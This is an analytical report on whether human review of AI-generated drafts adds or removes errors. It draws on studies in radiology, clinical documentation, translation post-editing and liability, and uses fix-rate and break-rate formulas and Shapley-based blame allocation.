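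Citing specific evidence looks more promising than explaining in general terms. Gor and colleagues found that explanations that cited specific clues in a question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The AI systems wrote their own explanations, so the ones that cited clues may have been better in other ways. People also trusted superficial features, such as quotations, more than the features that predicted a right answer. Citations could therefore make a wrong draft more persuasive to a reviewer who doesn't open them.

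In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. This is a correlation, and people who were already sceptical may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

The clearest improvement came from making people justify their decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or an irrelevant source of data. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and another also had to write down why. The main comparison covered 129 students.

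| Share of suggestions accepted | Flawed | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| No justification required | 65% | 81% |
| Written justification required | 41% | 86% |

The gap between how often students accepted sound suggestions and how often they accepted flawed ones grew from 16 points to 45. The students had not judged the suggestions beforehand, so the experiment also shows how to test a remedy without collecting a first answer from the reviewer.

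The result may not carry over fully to professional review. The students were revising their own writing, and half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a good drafting system would produce. Tao and colleagues also found that many justifications were superficial, and students still accepted two in five flawed suggestions. The experiment covered a single class activity, so it didn't test whether people would keep thinking about their reasons after writing hundreds of them. An employer could limit the burden by asking for reasons only for the statements that would do the most harm if wrong.

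Second opinions and "cognitive forcing", such as delaying the AI's answer or making people request it, can also interrupt quick acceptance, and Raees and Papangelis list both among the measures that improved reliance. But of all the interventions in the studies they reviewed, seven had a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect.

Teaching reviewers about AI does not remove the problem. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had received training in AI literacy.

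## Calculating whether review adds or subtracts value

Reviewers correct some wrong drafts and spoil some right ones. Whether errors fall overall depends on the share of wrong drafts they correct, the share of right drafts they spoil, and how many drafts were wrong to begin with.

### The fix-and-break formula

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong. The fix rate, f, is the share of wrong drafts that review turns into right results. The break rate, b, is the share of right drafts that review turns into wrong results. After review, the errors are the wrong drafts that nobody fixed plus the right drafts that somebody broke:

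joint error rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)b

Without review the error rate would be p. Review therefore removes pf and adds (1 − p)b, and it breaks even when

b = pf / (1 − p)

At any higher break rate, sending out the drafts unread would produce fewer errors. The table shows 1,000 drafts reviewed by people with a fix rate of 60% and a break rate of 2%:

| Wrong drafts | Left unfixed | Newly broken | Errors after review | Break-even b |
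|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 58 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 39 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 28 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | 24 | 0.6% |

The first row is the example from the first section, where review cut 100 errors to 58. The reviewers in the third row are just as skilled, but only 20 of their drafts are wrong and 980 are right, so they introduce more errors than they fix and the total rises from 20 to 28. Solving the break-even equation for p gives b/(b + f), so these reviewers reduce errors only when more than about 3.2% of drafts are wrong.

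To estimate f and b, an evaluator needs the saved drafts, the final versions and an independent reference standard, but not the human-alone results. The break rate is easy to neglect because it is small, and it takes many right drafts to measure. If reviewers spoil 4 of 200 right drafts, the estimate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 5%. With 50 wrong drafts per 1,000, that interval includes the break-even rate of 3.2%, so the data wouldn't show whether review helped. (Observed fix rates appear under "Evidence from radiology", "Evidence from translation post-editing" and "Evidence from legal drafting and court review".)

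Some analyses leave out the break rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives the accuracy of reviewed work as 1 − p(1 − q), where p is the AI's error rate and q is the chance that the person corrects an AI error. Under that formula, review can never lower accuracy, and the third row would end with 8 errors instead of 28.

However, reviewers do object to correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every flag on an error had fixed it and every flag on a correct output had spoiled it, review would have reduced the number of wrong outputs only if more than 18.5% were wrong to begin with. This estimate is pessimistic because a flag doesn't necessarily change the output, and the experts often disagreed with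 an output without changing their own ratings.

### Why the fix rate may fall as drafts improve

The table keeps f at 60%, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. One reason is the weakening incentive Gérard Cachon described. If an employer pays a bonus for each correct result and errors become ten times rarer, the bonus must be ten times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

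Even a reviewer who cares about the full cost of a missed error should check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, a missed error costs 600 minutes later on, and repairing one that the reviewer finds costs 10. The reviewer who minimises total time should then stop checking altogether once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that point, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate:

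| Share of drafts wrong | Best checking time | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% |
| 1% | Under 1 minute | 15% |

About 8.5 errors per 1,000 drafts remain after review in every row. Better drafts save the reviewer time, but they don't make the finished work more accurate until their error rate drops below 0.85%. The calculation also leaves out any errors that reviewers introduce into correct drafts.

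Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs against company filings. When 30% of the drafts were wrong and the reviewer was given that rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, though the actual rate was still 30%, it looked up far fewer figures and missed errors in 22.5% of the briefs, so its fix rate fell from 100% to 25%. The experiment shows that an expectation alone can lower an AI reviewer's fix rate, but not how people would respond.

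The evidence on people comes mostly from visual search, where observers miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People who expected few targets demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect.

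Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. A majority vote of seven students missed even more, because most of the individual votes on those images were wrong.

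People who are more cautious about reporting a target usually raise fewer false alarms too, so the break rate should fall along with the fix rate. Suppose the reviewers in the first table become more reluctant to change drafts and fix only 40% of the wrong ones. If their underlying ability is the same, their new break rate would be about 0.5% under the standard model of such decisions. With 20 wrong drafts in 1,000, they would leave 12 errors and add 5, for a total of 17, compared with 28 if they had reviewed as before. Reviewers who become less suspicious as drafts improve can therefore end up with fewer errors overall, even though they miss a larger share of the AI's mistakes.

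Document editing may not follow this pattern, because a reviewer who rewords drafts for style can introduce mistakes no matter how rare they think errors are. *Transparent systems, opaque results* also summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but by less than the improvement warranted. If f fell to 40% while b stayed at 2%, review would increase the number of wrong drafts from 20 to 32.

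Experiments that directly vary the quality of advice have given mixed results on whether people catch fewer errors when the advice is more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose vehicles for missions with help from a system that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of trials. People who saw a detailed display of the system's calculations rejected 76% of wrong advice from the less reliable system and 65% from the more reliable one. The rate did not fall among people with a simpler display, and the overall difference was not significant. An older study described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* found that people detected more failures when automation was less reliable.

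None of these experiments involved professionals editing documents in which one draft in 50 was wrong. The fix rate could plausibly fall in that setting, but the size of the fall is unknown.

### Weighing severity and reviewer time

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose that the 20 wrong drafts in the third row contain one error each, 5 of them grave and 15 minor, and that all the errors reviewers introduce are minor:

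| | Grave | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the drafts | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Fixed in review | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Added in review | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 1 | 27 | 28 |

Review removes four of the five grave errors but adds 12 minor ones, so it still adds 8 errors overall. With the default translation penalties of 25 for a critical error and 1 for a minor one, the total penalty falls from 140 to 52. Ignoring the reviewers' time, review is worthwhile whenever a grave error is more than three times as bad as a minor one.

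This conclusion depends on how serious the reviewers' new errors are. If 4 of the 20 new errors had been grave, such as deleting the "not" from a warning about alcohol, there would have been as many grave errors after review as before. An evaluator therefore has to grade the new errors as carefully as the original ones.

The fix rate also needs measuring separately for each kind of serious error. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of software that drafts medical notes from recorded consultations. Evaluators judged that 44% of the invented sentences and 16.7% of the omissions could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Omissions, which reviewers may find especially hard to spot, accounted for most of the errors, so a reviewer could catch most invented sentences and still miss many serious errors.

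To include the reviewers' time, an evaluator can express everything in minutes:

net value per draft = Σ cₖ × (removedₖ − addedₖ) − t

Here cₖ is the later loss, in minutes, from an error of severity k, "removed" and "added" are the average numbers of such errors that review removes and adds per draft, and t is the review time per draft. If each review takes 3 minutes, 1,000 drafts take 3,000 minutes. If a minor error takes 10 minutes to fix later, the 12 extra ones take another 120. Removing 4 grave errors justifies these 3,120 minutes only if each would have caused a loss equivalent to at least 780 minutes, or 13 hours. A wrong dose in a medicine leaflet could easily cause a larger loss than that, while a wrong measurement in a furniture catalogue might not.

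People often disagree about how much harm an error does, so Lijo recommends reporting the level of harm at which the decision would change. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Those who used GPT-4 after an overview of how to prompt it saved 11.5 minutes on average, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher than in the group without AI. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if finding and correcting a wrong answer later took less than 47 minutes.

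Organisations can also review only some of the drafts. In Wharton Human AI Research's summary, Alex Moehring of Purdue University suggests automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and having people focus on the harder ones. Suppose that 16 of the 20 wrong drafts are among 200 difficult cases and the other 4 are among 800 routine ones. With f at 60% and b at 2%, reviewing only the difficult cases leaves about 6 of their errors uncorrected and introduces about 4 new ones. Adding the 4 errors in the routine cases gives a total of about 14, compared with 28 if people review everything and 20 if they review nothing. If errors in routine cases can be grave, though, leaving those cases unreviewed may not be worth the risk.

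Before it drops review, an organisation needs good evidence that few enough drafts are wrong. It could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.2% if it checked 92 drafts and found no errors. But if the true rate is 2%, a sample of 92 will usually contain at least one error, and the organisation would need to check about 1,100 drafts to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3.2%.

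### The GPT-4 diagnosis trial and its successors

People who argue that human review can make AI worse often cite a trial from the end of 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

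The doctors weren't reviewing the answers that scored 92%, so the 16-point gap does not measure how much they made good drafts worse. Those answers came from a prompt that the researchers had refined, while each doctor typed their own questions and may never have seen an answer as good. The cases also suited the AI, since clinicians had already selected and summarised the relevant information. Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as support for AI diagnosis without a doctor's oversight.

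GPT-4 is now an old model, and several later trials found that people did gain from AI. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered questions about how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. Lijo lists the gain as 6.5 points and the extra time as about two minutes per case.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same format and cases as the diagnosis trial, with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own assessment and compare it with the doctor's. Doctors who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's assessment, although some of that gain may come from taking a second look. The AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures), which was not significantly different from the doctors' scores with AI. Doctors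 may have done better than in the earlier trial because the AI gave them a full assessment instead of leaving them to ask for one.

Among the doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Here the AI was in effect reviewing the doctor's work. The average scores can't show how many AI errors the doctors fixed or how many right answers they changed to wrong ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare each AI answer with the doctor's final answer to the same case.

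Results from 2026 also vary. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, physicians who saw a model's standard output were 5 points more accurate than those without AI, but the interval around that estimate ran from −1.8 to 11.8.

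Sánchez's October 2026 review still describes the 2024 study as the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, so it omits the later gains. Those gains are evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, both groups of doctors scored slightly below the AI alone.

### A large gain from editing speech-recognition notes

Review made a much clearer difference to notes that doctors dictated to older speech-recognition software. O´Kane and colleagues report that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, who studied 217 notes dictated in 2016, and they are shares of notes, not of errors:

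| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Errors of any kind per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 7.4 |
| After a professional transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 0.4 |
| After the doctor signed it | 17 (7.8%) | 0.3 |

The number of notes with a significant error fell by 121. O'Kane and colleagues cite this fall in a passage about clinicians editing and approving drafts, but transcriptionists accounted for 106 of the 121. A hospital that replaces transcriptionists with doctors checking their own notes can't assume it will get the same result.

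Zhou and colleagues' totals don't separate fixes from breaks, but they show that at most 17 of the 138 faulty notes stayed faulty to the end, so the two stages together had a fix rate of at least 88%. With so many faulty drafts, even a high break rate could not have cancelled the gain. The transcriptionists could also check the draft against the doctor's recording, and many of the software's mistakes were obvious nonsense.

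The reference standard may make the edited notes look slightly more accurate than they were. The researchers made their own transcripts from the recordings but used the transcriptionists' versions as a guide, so they could have repeated some of the same mistakes. This kind of bias is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

### Reasons for review that an accuracy score misses

A hospital or court may want a person to review drafts even if this doesn't reduce errors. The formula then gives the added work and errors. In the example with 20 wrong drafts, review takes 50 hours and leads to 8 extra errors per 1,000 drafts, before weighting for severity. The institution can also partly measure whether review delivers the other benefits it wants.

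One such benefit is accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard under which a system's behaviour must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. An auditor can check whether the reviewer had the authority to change the draft, access to the source material and enough time to read both. A signature alone proves little, since 16 signed notes in Zhou and colleagues' sample still contained the marks that transcriptionists leave for the doctor to fill in where a recording is unintelligible. No measurement can settle the moral and legal question of whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for an error they had little chance of catching.

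Contestability means that someone affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered. An organisation can measure how many people appeal, how long they wait, and how often an appeal corrects a wrong decision (the fix rate) or overturns a right one (the break rate). These rates cover only the people who appeal, who aren't a random sample. Contestability doesn't require a person to approve every draft in advance, as long as someone competent is available to hear appeals.

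Skills are the easiest of these benefits to measure, because an employer can test people without the AI. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period may explain some of the fall. These doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, so keeping a person in the process may not be enough to preserve skill. People who approve finished drafts get even less practice. In the Wharton discussion, Prasanna Tambe suggested periodically taking the AI away to keep people's skills sharp. This would also let the employer regularly measure how well people perform without it.

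The value of those skills depends partly on how often people have to work without the AI. If a person's unaided error rate rises from 15% to 20%, and the AI is unavailable for 2% of cases, the direct effect is one extra error per 1,000 cases. The indirect effect could be larger, because someone who can no longer do the task well is probably also less able to recognise a wrong draft.

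## Tracing errors to the draft or to the reviewer

An organisation that knows its error rate also needs to know where the remaining errors come from to decide whether to spend money on better drafts or better review. If it has kept the source material, the draft and the final version, it can see whether a mistake was already in the draft or appeared during review. It is much harder to find out whether the reviewer would have made the same mistake without the draft.

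### Comparing the source, the draft and the final text

*The Machine Translation Post-Editing Annotation System (MTPEAS)* (Bodart, Piette and Lefer, 2024) gives translation teachers a detailed scheme for this comparison. A teacher first marks the errors in a machine translation, before students edit it. The teacher then compares each student's version with the machine's and assigns one of seven categories to every change and to every marked error that the student left unchanged.

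The categories also apply to other documents. In this made-up example, an AI summarised a lease for a tenant, and a housing adviser edited the summary. The draft is wrong in the first four rows and right in the other three.

| Category | Lease | AI's draft | Adviser's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful edit | Two months' notice | "one month's notice" | "two months' notice" |
| Incomplete edit | Tenant pays for gas, water and electricity | "You pay for gas" | "You pay for gas and water" |
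| Unsuccessful edit | Deposit of £1,800 | "a £1,200 deposit" | "a £1,500 deposit" |
| Missing edit | Pets only with the landlord's consent | "Pets are allowed" | "Pets are allowed" |
| Value-adding edit | 12 months from 1 May 2026 | "12 months from 1 May 2026" | "12 months from 1 May 2026, ending on 30 April 2027" |
| Unnecessary edit | Landlord repairs the boiler | "The landlord must repair the boiler" | "The landlord has to repair the boiler" |
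| Error-introducing edit | Landlord must give 24 hours' notice of visits | "The landlord must give 24 hours' notice" | "The landlord should give 24 hours' notice" |

These counts supply most of the inputs to the fix-and-break formula, per passage instead of per document. The fix rate is the number of successful edits divided by the number of marked errors. The break rate also requires a count of the correct passages that the reviewer left alone, which the scheme does not label.

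Bodart and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 student translations. The students corrected 291 of 1,458 errors, a fix rate of 20%, counting each marked error once for every student who faced it. They also introduced 196 errors into correct passages, so their editing reduced the total by only 95.

Evaluators of professional work should change one feature of the scheme, which is that teachers mark only the errors they expect their students to catch, as Lefer and Bodart (2025) explain in *Student post-editing corpora*. This is fair for grading, but it leaves out the subtlest errors. If a reviewer missed one, it wouldn't be recorded, and if a reviewer corrected one, the correction would look like a value-adding edit to a correct passage.

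The scheme's results also depend on who applies it. When two raters who had helped develop it worked separately on the 30 translations, they picked out the same passages 82% of the time and gave those passages the same category 76% of the time. Their most common disagreement was over whether a change improved the text or was merely unnecessary, which hardly matters for tracing errors. But they also disagreed 74 times about whether a change was harmless or introduced an error, which is a lot compared with the final count of 196 introduced errors.

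### Errors in one translated news story

Mihalache and Varela Salinas (2026), in *Meaning-Making Process and Error Dynamics in ChatGPT-Mediated Translation*, used similar categories to trace errors in a German news story about inflation. Twenty translation students had ChatGPT translate the story into Spanish and then edited the result. The researchers coded 132 instances:

| What the student did | Instances | Share |
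|---|---|---|
| Corrected a ChatGPT error | 37 | 28.0% |
| Left a ChatGPT error in place | 23 | 17.4% |
| Replaced a ChatGPT error with a different error | 7 | 5.3% |
| Made a correct passage wrong | 28 | 21.2% |
| Replaced a correct passage with another correct one | 37 | 28.0% |

The paper summarises this as 50.8% ChatGPT-related errors, 21.2% errors introduced by students and 28.0% preferential changes. Comparing the first two figures overstates ChatGPT's share of the errors in the finished translations, because the 50.8% includes the 37 errors that students corrected.

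The finished translations contained 58 errors. ChatGPT made 23 of them, students introduced 28 into correct passages, and the other 7 were failed corrections. The paper counts those 7 as ChatGPT-related in one total and as student errors in another, so the split between ChatGPT and the students is either 30 to 28 or 23 to 35. The students fixed 55% of ChatGPT's errors but lowered the total only from 67 to 58, because they added so many of their own.

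Students' review was weakest on verb tense. They corrected only 3 of ChatGPT's 12 verb tense errors, compared with 10 of its 17 terminology errors.

The percentages are a poor guide to professional work. The story was only 127 words long, and most of the students' German was below the level their course aimed for. The authors did the coding themselves, and one of them taught the course.

Eight of the 20 students also had no coded instances. The paper says that all the changes these students made were correct and necessary, but correcting a ChatGPT error would have counted as an instance. The paper's explanation therefore requires that their drafts contained no errors, although the other 12 students used the same prompt and got drafts with 5.6 errors on average. It seems at least as likely that the coding of these eight translations was incomplete.

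### Whether the reviewer would have erred alone

When an error in the AI's draft remains after review, the AI made the mistake and the reviewer did not correct it. The draft caused the final error only if the reviewer would have decided correctly without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm from a decision aid in this way.

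In the report's running example, reviewers get 150 of 1,000 cases wrong alone and 58 wrong with drafts. Let x be the number of cases they would get right alone but get wrong with a draft:

| | Right with draft | Wrong with draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 850 − x | x | 850 |
| Wrong alone | 92 + x | 58 − x | 150 |
| Total | 942 | 58 | 1,000 |

An experiment with separate arms gives only the totals, because no reviewer handles the same case both with and without a draft. Any x from 0 to 58 fits those totals. If x is 0, the drafts rescued 92 cases and spoiled none. If x is 58, they rescued 150 and spoiled 58. The net benefit is 92 cases either way, so the experiment can measure it well but can't show how many of the remaining errors the drafts caused.

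Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited data from a randomised experiment can't determine the number, except in special cases such as when everyone in one arm has the same outcome.

Kallus also shows that sorting cases by what the evaluator knows about them can narrow the range. If the AI produced drafts for both arms, the evaluator knows which cases had a wrong draft, even where reviewers never saw it. The first section's table of mostly separate errors supplies the figures for people working alone:

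| | Wrong alone | Wrong with draft | Possible values of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases with a wrong draft | 15 | 40 | 25 to 40 |
| 900 cases with a right draft | 135 | 18 | 0 to 18 |
| All 1,000 cases | 150 | 58 | 25 to 58 |

Among the cases with wrong drafts, at most 15 of the 40 errors could have happened anyway, so the drafts caused at least 25. These counts don't identify which errors the drafts caused. If a client asks about one draft error that survived review, and nothing else is known about the case, the evaluator can only say that the chance that the reviewer, working alone, would have avoided it is between 62.5% and 100%.

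Getting an exact number requires assumptions. In this example, x is exactly 25 if a correct draft never leads a reviewer to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it, and a wrong draft never leads a reviewer to a right answer when they would have been wrong without it. Neither assumption is safe, because a reviewer can damage a correct draft by rewording it, and an odd statement in a wrong draft can prompt a reviewer to look something up.

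Straitouri and colleagues make such an assumption about systems that give people a shortlist of answers to choose from. They caution that no experiment can verify it, because it compares what a person did with what that person would have done in otherwise identical circumstances.

### Omissions

Omissions are harder to trace because there is no faulty sentence to mark. If the lease renews automatically and neither the AI nor the adviser mentions it, every sentence in the summary may be true, and comparing the draft with the final version won't reveal the omission.

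The evaluator has to list the facts from the source that the document should contain, preferably before reading the draft. If the draft lacks one of these facts, adding it is a successful edit and failing to add it is a missing edit. If the reviewer deletes one that the draft contains, that is an error-introducing edit.

Some omissions start before the draft is written. If nobody gave the AI or the adviser the page with the renewal clause, a better model wouldn't have helped, so the evaluator also needs to record what material each had.

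Reviewers can miss an omission when a draft reads fluently. *BlAInded by Fluency* (Scourneau and De Faria Pires, 2026) applies MTPEAS to more and less idiomatic drafts. In one draft, an AI translated a phrase about horrified "European populations" into French as shocked "public opinion", dropping the word "European". Three of the six students who edited that version didn't restore it.

An AI can also cause a person to miss something by failing to report it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, the same radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their false negative rate was 2.7% without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. If the images were equally difficult in both conditions, the AI caused at least 87% of those misses, since at most 2.7 of the 20.7 percentage points would have been missed without it.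 But the radiologists' false positive rate without AI was 51.4%, so they may have missed few abnormalities partly because they called so many images abnormal.

### Dividing credit and blame

The simplest method, last touch, assigns all the blame to whoever handled the document last. Courts do something similar when they sanction lawyers for filing citations that an AI invented. A counterfactual method instead measures how much difference each party's failure made. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages that difference over every order in which the failures could have occurred.

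The three methods can give very different answers. Say an AI drafts a hospital discharge letter with a wrong dose, and a doctor skims the letter and signs it. From tests with seeded errors, the hospital knows that careful reviewers catch this kind of mistake 60% of the time. The chance of a wrong dose in the final letter is therefore:

- 0% if the draft is right, assuming that even a skimming doctor wouldn't spoil it
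- 40% if the draft is wrong and the doctor checks carefully
- 100% if the draft is wrong and the doctor skims

Under the counterfactual method, a correct draft would have lowered the chance of error from 100% to 0%, so the draft's share is 100%. Careful checking would have lowered it to 40%, so the doctor's share is 60%. The shares add up to more than 100% because either party could have prevented the error.

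The Shapley value is each failure's average effect over the two orders in which the failures can be added, starting from a correct draft and a careful doctor. If the draft goes wrong first, the error adds 40 points and the skimming then adds 60. If the doctor skims first, the skimming adds nothing and the wrong draft then adds 100. The average is 70 points for the draft and 30 for the doctor.

| Method | Draft | Doctor | Total |
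|---|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 100% | 60% | 160% |
| Shapley value | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Last touch is easy to apply and makes clear who must answer for the letter, but it gives the hospital no reason to fix the drafts. The counterfactual shares are the most useful for deciding what to improve, because they estimate what each improvement would have prevented. These shares depend on what replaces the draft. If 20% of doctors writing from scratch would have given the wrong dose, the draft's share is 80% rather than 100% when the alternative is no draft.

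Shapley shares always add up to the total, so they suit dividing a fixed sum, such as compensation. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) justifies them on the grounds that only the Shapley value meets three conditions. The shares must account for all of the blame, parties who make the same difference must get equal shares, and a party's share must not fall when the difference it makes grows.

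Shapley credit can give a misleading picture of whether review helps. In the previous section, reviewers received 1,000 drafts, 20 of them wrong, and ended up with 28 wrong results, so sending out the drafts unread would have been more accurate. But if the same reviewers would get 850 cases right alone, and no case gets done without at least one of the reviewers or the AI, the reviewers' Shapley credit is 421 of the 972 right results. This is the average of what they contribute when they work first (850) and when they come after the AI (−8).

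Shapley values give two parties who do identical work half of the credit each, because they average each party's marginal credit over the orders in which the two could contribute. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which uses Shapley values to reward teams of AI agents, argues that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no marginal credit, but this is true only when the duplicate comes second.

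### Cause and responsibility

A reviewer can contribute to an error without deserving blame for it. A doctor might check the letter carefully and still miss the wrong dose, as 40% of careful colleagues would. Malpractice law makes a similar distinction. In the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to show both that the doctor fell short of a duty of care and that this caused the injury.

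Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, isolated the question of care. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, either following or rejecting an AI's recommendation. The researchers told them that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, and asked only whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made it. The 1,202 Americans gave these average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

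| Dose given | AI recommended this dose | AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher with the AI's support. This repeats a finding in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The effect was less consistent in Germany. Among 248 German physicians, the AI's support made no significant difference to ratings of the standard dose (6.03 against 5.79). German laypeople gave the AI's support some weight for the standard dose but almost none for the nonstandard one. All these ratings come from one scenario, and all the averages were on the favourable side of the scale, so they don't show how often a doctor would lose a case.

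Experiments with mock jurors found larger effects. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
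| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often it misses things | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants were more forgiving of the same mistake when the radiologist had agreed with a wrong AI than when the radiologist had overruled a correct one. If real juries react the same way, reviewers have a reason to accept drafts they doubt, which would lower the fix rate. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the study, says that radiologists already have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary follow-up tests as a result.

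How a radiologist uses AI also affects whether people blame them for an error. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports an experiment in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI.

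In the version with two readings, the radiologist would certainly have missed the bleed without the AI, yet participants blamed the radiologist less. They seem to have been judging how careful the radiologist was rather than who caused the error. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Hindsight distorts these judgements. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a specialist for missing it. A manager who already knows where the mistake in a draft is can likewise judge the reviewer too harshly. To judge a reviewer fairly, the manager can give the draft to comparable reviewers, mixed in with ordinary work, and see how many catch the error.

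## Evidence from radiology

AI helps radiologists either by giving advice, such as the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia, or by drafting the report. Researchers have measured fairly closely how advice affects errors. Studies of drafts have mostly measured time and overall quality, and provide little evidence on how many wrong drafts radiologists correct.

### Advice from an AI that beats most radiologists

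In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history made the radiologists more accurate, but the predictions did not change their accuracy on average.

AI assistance did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than about three quarters of them, as Alex Moehring explains in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025). The radiologists did take the AI's predictions into account, since their answers moved towards them. They became more accurate when its predictions were confident, particularly that a finding was absent. When its predictions were uncertain, they did worse than they had without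 it, and the two effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing gain to two biases. One is "AI neglect", or giving the AI's prediction less weight than its accuracy warrants. The other, as in Kong and colleagues' model, is double counting, which arises because the AI and the radiologist look at the same image.

A hypothetical case shows why double counting does the most harm when the AI is unsure. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a hazy patch on one patient's scan and puts the chance of pneumonia at 30%. The AI also gives 30%, based on the same patch, so it adds no information and the correct estimate is still 30%.

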